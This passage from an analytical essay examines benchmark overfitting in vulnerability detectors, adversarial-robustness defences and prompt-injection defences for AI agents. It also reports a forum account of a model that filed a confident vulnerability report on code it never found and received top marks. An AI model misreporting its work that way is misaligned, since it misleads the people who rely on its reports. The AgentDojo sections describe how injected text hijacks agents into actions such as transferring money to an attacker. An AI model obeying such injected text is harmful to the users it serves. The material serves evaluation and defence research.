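SonarSource's account shows that at least one vendor tuned its analyser to the OWASP Benchmark. It doesn't establish overfitting, because the changes the company describes address features of ordinary Java code, and it rejected changes that it thought would help only on the suite. Checkmarx's instructions are the best evidence of overfitting, because the company recommends a setting for the suite that it considers wrong for normal use. ShiftLeft's high score and the rise in FindSecurityBugs' score could each reflect either a better tool or a closer fit to the suite.

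The studies of real vulnerabilities show that written cases are unrepresentative, at least of the flaws that survive in released software. They can't show how much tuning raised scores, because none of them compared versions of a tool from before and after its developers started using a suite. FindSecurityBugs would suit such a comparison because its code is open, Secodis identifies the two versions between which its score more than tripled, and Li and colleagues have published their 165 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. If version 1.4.6 distinguished the vulnerable program from the repaired one in those pairs no better than version 1.4.0 did, the result would give Secodis's suspicion the support it now lacks.

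## Machine-learned vulnerability detectors on public vulnerability datasets

A machine-learned vulnerability detector learns from many functions labelled vulnerable or safe, rather than following rules written by developers. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. SonarSource could judge an OWASP test case unrealistic and decline to write a rule for it, but nobody makes that choice during training. The test functions usually come from the same dataset as the training functions, so a model that learns an incidental pattern in the labels also scores higher on the test.

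### How a fixing commit becomes a labelled function

BigVul, one of the most popular datasets, holds functions from open-source C and C++ programs. Its creators collected commits (recorded changes to a program's code) that fixed known vulnerabilities. For each function that such a commit changed, they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also labelled all unchanged functions safe. Researchers typically split a dataset like this at random, with about 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. The detector is usually a language model already trained on a large amount of code. It reads one function and outputs the probability that the function is vulnerable.

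Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers on machine-learned vulnerability detectors from leading venues. In 88% of them, the detector had to classify a single function as vulnerable or not. BigVul appeared in 36 of the papers, as did Devign, a dataset of functions from FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU.

Many of BigVul's labels are wrong because a fixing commit often changes harmless functions too. To fix a buffer overflow, for example, a developer may add a buffer-size argument to a function and then update every place that calls it, and BigVul labels all the callers as vulnerable. When Risse and colleagues checked 100 of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions by hand, only 39 were vulnerable. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 25% are. Because these errors follow a pattern, a detector can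 match the wrong labels by predicting which functions developers tend to edit during a fix, whereas random errors would lower its score.

Duplicates and random splits also raise detectors' test scores. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had an exact copy in the training set, as did 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, a similar dataset. One commit may repair the same mistake in several functions, and a random split can divide them between the training and test sets. It can even put a repaired function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set.

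### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove these advantages. They merged BigVul with three other datasets, stripped spaces and line breaks from every function, and discarded any that were then identical. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that the commit changed, or if the vulnerability's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database pointed to it. Manual checks found 86% of the labels correct under the first rule and 92% under the second. They kept functions from the same commit together and split the commits by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones.

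One of the measures they reported was F1, which is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct and R is the share of vulnerable functions that it flags. The results for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% |
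| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% |

Accuracy is useless here, because a detector that flagged nothing would classify 97.3% of PrimeVul's test functions correctly. Together, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that StarCoder2 found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable test functions after training on BigVul, and about 85 after training on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues considered F1 inadequate too, because it doesn't reflect how much false alarms matter when nearly all code is safe. They proposed measuring the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it wrongly flags at most 0.5% of safe ones. By this measure, StarCoder2 missed 89.6% even when trained and tested on PrimeVul.

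StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul for more than one reason. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%, against about 4.5% in BigVul), but this alone would have lowered F1 only to about 57%, assuming the model kept its detection and false-alarm rates from BigVul. Part of the fall also comes from training on one dataset and testing on another, since F1 rose to 18% when both were PrimeVul. The 50-point gap between 68% and 18% is therefore a fairer measure of how much easier BigVul is. Ding and colleagues changed the labels, duplicates and dates together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

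Ding and colleagues also tested models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version, which shared at least 80% of their text. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, judged both functions correctly in 12.9% of pairs and both wrongly in 8.3%. A model that could not tell them apart would get both right as often as both wrong, so GPT-4 had some ability to distinguish them, though very little. They concluded that GPT-4 did no better than guessing, because random guessing gets both right in 22.7% of pairs. But a model scores low on that measure if it usually gives both functions the same verdict, as GPT-4 did.

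### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether detectors depend on irrelevant features of the text. They rewrote the test functions of two datasets in each of 11 ways that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a function, reordering its parameters, inserting code that never runs, or adding a comment. They then measured six detectors, all based on language models, after training them on the original code, on code rewritten in the same way as the test functions, and on code rewritten in a different way.

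| Training functions | Change in accuracy on Devign | Change in F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Rewritten in the same way | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Rewritten in a different way | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

All changes in performance are measured against a detector trained and tested on original code. Training on the kind of rewriting used in the test recovered most of the loss, but training on a different kind increased it. When Risse and Böhme trained detectors on a random mixture of all the rewritings except the one in the test, the detectors recovered part of the loss, perhaps because some rewritings resemble each other.

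This experiment tests for overfitting more directly than most. When a tool does worse on new cases, as the static analysers did on real Java vulnerabilities, the new cases may simply be harder. Here, each rewritten function keeps the original's flaw, or lack of one, so the right answer stays the same. The rewriting itself also didn't make the task much harder, since detectors trained on the same kind of rewriting did almost as well as before. The third condition shows overfitting in the strict sense, because the gains from training on one kind of rewriting did not carry over to another.

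The detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on Devign, where calling every function safe would score about 54%, so even a small average loss of 2.5 points removes over a fifth of their lead. Average accuracy also doesn't show how often individual verdicts change, because a rewriting can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025), which used 16 rewritings on Devign, two of the same detectors changed their verdict in 49% of cases. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) also found that most models did worse after such rewriting. Ordinary training is enough to produce this effect, so these results don't show that developers deliberately tuned their detectors to a dataset.

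Risse and Böhme's other experiment is harder to interpret. They paired Devign's vulnerable functions with the repaired versions, and the detectors' average accuracy fell from 65.7% to 43.4%. They took this as evidence that the detectors can't distinguish a vulnerability from its repair. But a detector that always gave both versions the same label would score 50%, and one of the six scored only 29.4%, so it must have been responding to some difference between the versions and often labelling them the wrong way round. Formatting is one possible cause, because the repaired functions were not in the original dataset and the team had to extract them separately.

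### Whether a function is enough to go on

Better labels and splits can't help if a function's code alone doesn't determine whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function in a machine-learning library that divides by one of its arguments, the number of pieces to split some data into. If the argument is zero, the program crashes. Whether it can be zero depends on the calling code, which the detector doesn't see.

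To learn how common this is, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in BigVul, Devign and a newer dataset, DiverseVul. They judged that 151 were actually vulnerable, and that confirming any of these required seeing code or conditions outside the function. They also examined 90 functions labelled as safe, and for 82 of them they could imagine surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

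Risse and colleagues conclude that researchers can't soundly test detectors on isolated functions. This is convincing if a detector has to be certain, but it only has to estimate a probability. A function that divides by an unchecked argument is more suspicious than one that checks it first, and a human reviewer would reasonably want the unchecked one flagged. One of the study's labelling rules also favoured the result. If developers could have fixed a flaw either in a function or in its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable, and such a flaw always depends on the caller.

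In a final experiment that doesn't depend on this argument, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word appears in a function, with no information about the order of the code. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, compared with 68%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, compared with 48%. Word counts don't show whether a program checks a value before or after using it, so a detector can get most of a top score on BigVul without that information. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the best detectors rely on the same cues.

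### Contamination by published vulnerabilities

Newer systems often use a general-purpose language model that can search a whole codebase rather than a single function. But the model may have read about the vulnerability during training. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that Juliet, the OWASP Benchmark and many published vulnerabilities are likely to be in the training data of current models. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of 26 public Python projects, acknowledges that models have probably seen some or all of them. As a partial safeguard, it includes 120 harmless pieces of code that a scanner might wrongly flag, on the reasoning that remembering a file as vulnerable won't help a model avoid them. This works if the model remembers only that the file is vulnerable, but a model that remembers the exact flaw could still tell the vulnerable code from the harmless code.

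Evertz and colleagues showed that leaking test data into fine-tuning raises F1. The effect of ordinary pre-training is less clear, because a model may have seen a vulnerable function without learning that it is vulnerable. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, studied 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found that 84% of those nominally contaminated carried no usable memorisation signal. In many cases the other datasets did not contain the vulnerable function. The models also made their characteristic errors on data from after their training cutoff. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors on vulnerabilities published after training. This suggests that contamination isn't the main cause of bad reasoning, but a model could still recall the right verdict on an old vulnerability and justify it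 badly.

A model can also look up the answer during the test. *SIExBench* (2026), which tests the repair of flaws that expose sensitive information, blocked the agents' network access except for requests to the model's provider, but later found that one provider's own web search was still on. The agent fixed 64 flaws with the search on and 58 with it off. Some of that difference could be chance, but a cutoff date does not prevent this kind of leak.

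### Tests on bugs disclosed after training

To control for contamination, *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates out the vulnerabilities published after each model's training cutoff and asks researchers to report F1 both on the full set and on these later cases alone. The later cases serve as a held-out set only until developers train the next model on newer data. Disclosure dates are also an imperfect guide to what a model has seen, because a project may publish a fix before it announces the vulnerability.

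*N-Day-Bench*, by the developer mufeedvh, describes a benchmark that deals with this expiry by collecting new cases every month. A model gets a copy of a real project from just before a vulnerability was fixed, explores it with up to 24 commands, and writes a report. The benchmark grades the report against an answer key drawn from the security advisory. According to Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026), the scores in April 2026 were 83.93% for GPT-5.4, 80.13% for GLM-5.1, 79.95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

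These scores are far above anything in PrimeVul, but there is reason to doubt them. In *N-Day-Bench*, a forum discussion of the results, the user sigmoid10 described a case in which neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 could find the file named in the prompt. GPT-5.4 gave up, and the benchmark recorded a miss. Claude used all its commands, wrote a report anyway, and received the grade "excellent". If this account is right, a model can earn credit for a plausible guess about code it never read, and keeping the cases fresh doesn't prevent that. Naming the file also makes the task much easier than searching an entire project.

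*ZeroDayBench* sets a harder task, in which agents have to find and patch 22 novel critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. It concluded that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this on their own. All three models and several of those in the April results now have successors, so neither set of results describes the best models of late 2026.

Finding a previously unknown vulnerability that is later confirmed is stronger evidence that a model can find bugs than a score on a public dataset, because the model had no published answer to remember. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the company's evaluation system came across three such vulnerabilities, two in the Git server Soft Serve and one in the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The maintainers worked with Irregular to fix all three. Such discoveries show that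 a system can find new vulnerabilities, but judging how reliably it does so would require knowing how many it missed and how many false alarms people had to check.

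## Image-classifier defences and the first standard attack suites

Risse and Böhme chose in advance how to rewrite their test functions without changing the functions' behaviour. Researchers who attack image classifiers apply a harsher test: for each image, they search for a change that will make one particular classifier fail. They also found, years before anyone was defending language models, that attack tests could make defences look stronger than they were. One defence after another withstood the existing attacks and then failed against an attack designed for it.

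### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong even though it looks almost the same as one that the classifier gets right. A digital image usually stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. Under the most common rule for CIFAR-10, one of the image collections that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change δ must satisfy

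‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε = 8/255,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so even in whole steps there are up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions of it. The limit is low enough that the correct label should be the same for all of them.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it gets right under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images on which the attack fails. The remaining share is the attack success rate, counted per image. The reported accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a success proves that an image is vulnerable, while a failure may just mean that the attack was poor.

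Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a small step that increases the error, trims any value that goes over the limit, and repeats. PGD requires full access to the model, which the attacker has in most of these tests. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs.

### Nine defences from one conference

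In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out defences with a mathematical proof and one that claimed protection only against black-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for depriving the attacker of a useful gradient while leaving the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

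Thermometer encoding, one of the six, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so it has no usable gradient. Its creators combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so the encoding had weakened the model. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed figure.

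These results are a little like those on LAVA-M, where a fuzzer could do well by handling the one thing that all the bugs had in common. The standard attacks all needed a gradient, so a defence could do well by removing it, even unintentionally. Thermometer encoding was designed to make the network respond less linearly to its input, and it removed the gradient as a side effect.

Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every defence with an adaptive attack once its design is complete. They compared this final attack to scoring a model on test data. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

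### Thirteen more, most of them already tested adaptively

Researchers took up the advice, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. The developers of almost all these defences had already run tests they called adaptive. The team picked the thirteen to cover different ideas, so they were not a random sample, but it reported results for every defence it picked.

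One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had been adapted to an earlier defence. Another was to adapt only part of the attack. The Odds Are Odd proposed a defence that adds random noise to an image and looks for unusual shifts in the classifier's scores. The paper claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples, and it tested the defence with an attack that accounted for the noise. But that attack still tried to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer, and the excessive confidence made the images detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for scores like those of an ordinary image, and the defence detected none of their adversarial examples.

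They used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

A month later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to automate as much of the work as possible. Many defences had looked strong because their developers ran PGD with badly chosen settings. AutoAttack instead runs four attacks with the same settings for every model.

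Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps and, at intervals, halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the error. The second version also uses an error measure whose gradient doesn't vanish when all of a classifier's scores are multiplied by a large constant. Such scaling changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it can shrink the gradient of the usual error measure to zero. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. On one model, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48% and the second reduced it to zero.

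Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. In the one exception, the original authors had used a far more expensive attack and got a figure 0.03 points lower. Five of the CIFAR-10 results show how uneven the losses were:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
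|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training (2018 version) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% |

The defence with the highest claimed score drops to third place, well behind the 2018 version of adversarial training that it had appeared to beat by more than 20 points. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had found that models scored lower on new images but stayed in almost the same order. Here, changing the attack on the same images reordered the defences. A generally harder test would have lowered all five scores by more similar amounts, so the original attacks must have been particularly poorly suited to some of the defences.

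Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### A leaderboard with two scores

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They exclude models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop for each image, because such defences often disable standard attacks without adding much robustness. The maintainers acknowledge these restrictions could bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if a reliable standard test becomes available.

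The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks made for a single defence. One reason is that every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest valid result is closest to the true value. The other is that Croce and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call "overadaptation" of new defences to AutoAttack. Each entry therefore has two scores, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest attack known.

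They also added an automatic warning, prompted by a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and is intended to spoil the gradient. Its creators reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction, which is suspicious because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered accuracy to 7.4%. (Tramèr and colleagues had reduced another model with the same defence from 50% to 0.16%.) AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

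Developers might also have fitted their models to the CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on other versions of CIFAR-10, including one that Recht and colleagues had collected, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new ones. This is some reassurance about the images, but the experiment couldn't test whether models were fitted to the attack, because it used the same attack throughout.

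### A fixed list and a fixed procedure

AutoAttack is fixed in a different sense from LAVA-M or the OWASP Benchmark. Suppose that researchers attack one classifier, save the altered images, and use them to test every later defence. The score of a defence f on n images is then the share for which

f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ,

where xᵢ is an original image, yᵢ is its correct label, and δᵢ is a saved change that is the same for every defence. This is a fixed list. A developer can train on it, and the next model may classify every saved image correctly while remaining just as vulnerable to new ones.

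With AutoAttack, the change depends on the defence:

δᵢ = A(f, xᵢ, yᵢ).

AutoAttack's procedure A is fixed, but it searches for new adversarial images for each model f, so training on images found against earlier models doesn't help. Adversarial training similarly generates new images as the model improves, which may be why it has held up so well. An adaptive attack goes further than AutoAttack because a person studies f and then revises A itself.

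Attacking a defence directly is usually a harder test than reusing images made by attacking a different model, but only if the attack's search works on that defence. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its own gradient attack, whose search the defence had disabled. Images made by attacking a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, and Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30%. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best attacks that reuse images from another model typically succeed less than half the time.

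Collections of jailbreak prompts and injected instructions are mostly fixed lists, so a good score on one is weaker evidence of robustness than a good score under AutoAttack. For this reason, researchers who later re-tested twelve language-model defences used adaptive attacks. Building an equivalent of AutoAttack for language is difficult, partly because there is no agreed limit like ε on how an attacker may word a request.

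### Defences that fit AutoAttack

A defence can still exploit predictable features of a fixed procedure. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) objected that AutoAttack's component attacks are chosen without knowledge of the defence, and introduced a tool that searches for a suitable attack for each model. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Some adaptation can therefore be automated, though the paper concedes that such tools could not invent truly new attacks.

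The clearest evidence comes from RobustBench itself. In several entries, developers added a component to a model already on the leaderboard, so the original model is a natural control. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10, and the last is for CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with more classes.

| Added component | Original model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
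|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases the component raised the AutoAttack score, and the gain vanished under an attack that took account of the component. The images, the limit on changes and the underlying model were the same, so this is overfitting to the attack procedure, though it may not have come from tuning. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the developers kept these components because of their AutoAttack scores or had other reasons to expect them to work. Whether the components did harm is also less certain, because attackers may have given the original models less attention. AutoAttack's automatic warning marked the Neural ODE entry but none of the MeanSparse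 ones.

The gap can be much larger for defences that the leaderboard would exclude. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the results from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues averaged out the randomness, attacked a version that combined the layers more simply, and then used the resulting images on the full defence. With further adjustments, accuracy fell to about 11%. They tested only 100 images, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to attribute to the small sample. The paper, co-written by AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, says that running AutoAttack off the shelf is not sufficient.

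Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. Stanislav Fort, who co-created the defence, found a bug in the first version of that paper's attack that let the changes to images grow to ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence and checks that the changes stay within the limit, which is easy when the limit is a number.

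*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) similarly criticises benchmarks for applying attacks "blindly" and, apart from AutoAttack's warnings and RobustBench's flag, not checking for the known ways gradient attacks fail. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that AutoAttack's changes to images at the usual limit are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. If so, the benchmark may be a poor model of real attacks. However, AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, and detectors can fail against attackers that do, as the one in *The Odds Are Odd* did.

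### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack and RobustBench are still the standard. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. RobustBench's description presents AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, up from 44.04% for the 2018 version of adversarial training and about 66% for the best model of 2020. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%. *VanillaBench* found that recent robust models had come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unaltered images, but a substantial gap remained, especially on CIFAR-100.

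The newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard dated from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have lost interest and stopped submitting models. The best model still failed on about a quarter of the images, under a limit that the field had used for roughly eight years.

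## AgentDojo: prompt-injection defences scored on fixed attacks

AutoAttack searches for new adversarial images for each classifier it tests. Prompt-injection researchers had nothing similar when Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced *AgentDojo*, a test suite for AI agents. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read email or make a payment. AgentDojo's attacks use the same wording against every defence, and several defences have cut their success rate to close to zero. Other teams have since attacked agents in the same simulated workplaces with newly written text and got very different results.

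### Four simulated workplaces

AgentDojo simulates an office system with email, a calendar and files (Workspace), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Every user task meets every injection task in the same environment, so for Workspace, Slack, travel and banking the number of security cases is

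40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

In each case, AgentDojo hides the attacker's text in something the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as an email or a web page. When the agent has finished, a short program checks the state of the environment, such as whether the money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

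AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attack succeeds. An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the other two measures.

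The original attacks are four templates, each a fixed text into which the software inserts the injection task. The most effective, called "Important message", succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. Counting a case as a success for the attacker if any of the four templates worked raised the rate by about 10 percentage points. A fixed attack can also fail because of small details in its text rather than because of a defence. In one comparison, addressing the model by the wrong name cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%.

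Debenedetti and colleagues tested four defences against only the "Important message" attack. The best was a tool filter, which has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data. It lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs the agent to send or change something. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The tool filter would score worse on a suite with more such cases, even if the attack stayed the same.

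### How the built-in attacks became the usual test

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark". They designed it to let researchers add an attack by writing a single function, and warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any one specific attack. Two years later, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing prompt-injection defences, still classed AgentDojo's attacks as static. Its own tests of defences on AgentDojo also used the default template.

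Convenience probably explains much of this. The built-in attacks are ready to run, and two defences are easy to compare only if both were tested against the same attack. AgentDojo's own test of defences also used one template, which gave later papers a format to follow. An adaptive attack takes developers extra work and makes their own defence score worse.

Cost is another likely reason. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, allowed one of their adaptive attacks up to 200 runs of the agent per case. On the 420 AgentDojo cases that they used for fixed attacks, that could take

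420 × 200 = 84,000

runs for one defence, compared with 420 for one template. They considered this prohibitively expensive and used 40 cases.

### From 11% to 81%

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a re-test published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The re-test used an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for this model, developing them on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and measuring them on the rest. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack succeeded in 81%.

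The held-out tasks guard against overfitting by the attackers, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. Both figures are for the same model and kind of task, so the 70-point difference must come from the attacks.

The upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. Training on text similar to AgentDojo's templates could explain that, but so could a more general improvement, so the result doesn't establish that Anthropic tuned the model to those templates. CAISI ran the new attacks only on the upgraded model. Running them on the predecessor as well would have been a useful control. If they had also succeeded about 81% of the time there, the upgrade would have protected only against the older attacks.

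CAISI doesn't say how many attempts per case lie behind the 11% and 81%. In a separate experiment on five injection tasks, it repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success:

1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 100%.

The actual 80% suggests that some attacks fail nearly every time, while others eventually succeed if repeated. A rate based on single attempts can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent.

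### Forty cases chosen for their weakness

He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, using two small open models. The fixed attacks were five families of templates, run on 420 AgentDojo cases. The six adaptive attacks rewrite the injected text after observing how the defended agent responds. Three search through alternative wordings, and one of these is based on the 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defences. The other three train a separate attacker model. Like AutoAttack, all six are fixed procedures that produce a new attack for each defence.

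The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, one of the two models. PIGuard is a classifier that screens incoming data, MELON compares the agent's behaviour with that of a second, hidden run, and MetaSecAlign retrains the model to ignore instructions in its data. RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, average | Fixed attacks, strongest | Adaptive attacks, average | Adaptive attacks, strongest |
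|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 5.7% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The rise in PIGuard's highest rate from 5.7% to 50% is not a pure effect of adaptation, because the cases changed too. For the adaptive attacks, He and colleagues took ten cases from each environment in which the undefended model had already fallen to a simple fixed attack. Let v be the share of all cases that are vulnerable in this sense, r the attack success rate against the defence on those cases, and s the rate on the rest. The rate over the whole suite is then

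vr + (1 − v)s.

Suppose that 30% of cases are vulnerable and the defence fails in half of them and in none of the others. Its failure rate would be 50% on the selected cases but only 15% over the suite. The attack probably succeeds in some of the unselected cases, but less often than in the selected ones, so 50% is likely to overstate its success rate across AgentDojo. With only 40 cases, the standard error of a 50% rate is about 8 points.

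The undefended model provides a better comparison. Its average attack success rate was almost the same in both tests, 33.3% on the full set with fixed attacks and 32.1% on the selected cases with adaptive ones. PIGuard cut that rate by about 90% in the first test and not at all in the second. MELON's reduction shrank from 88% to 35%, and MetaSecAlign's from 89% to 61%. Results on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, were similar, except that MELON gave no protection on average against the adaptive attacks. The selection of vulnerable cases can't easily explain why the defences lost so much of their advantage, because the undefended model was tested on the same 40 cases.

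The adaptive attacks were far from the strongest possible. On the undefended model, at least one simple template had succeeded in each of the 40 cases, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of them. An attacker who tried the templates first and then the search would have done better.

He and colleagues also ran a small training experiment that comes closer to showing overfitting. They trained Qwen3-4B to resist fixed attacks and examples generated by an attacker model, then tested it on five families of templates they had kept out of the fixed training attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated examples had converged on wording typical of two of the other four families, so even the average may overstate how well the resistance carries over to new attacks. Risse and Böhme similarly found that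 training vulnerability detectors on one kind of rewriting did not help with another.

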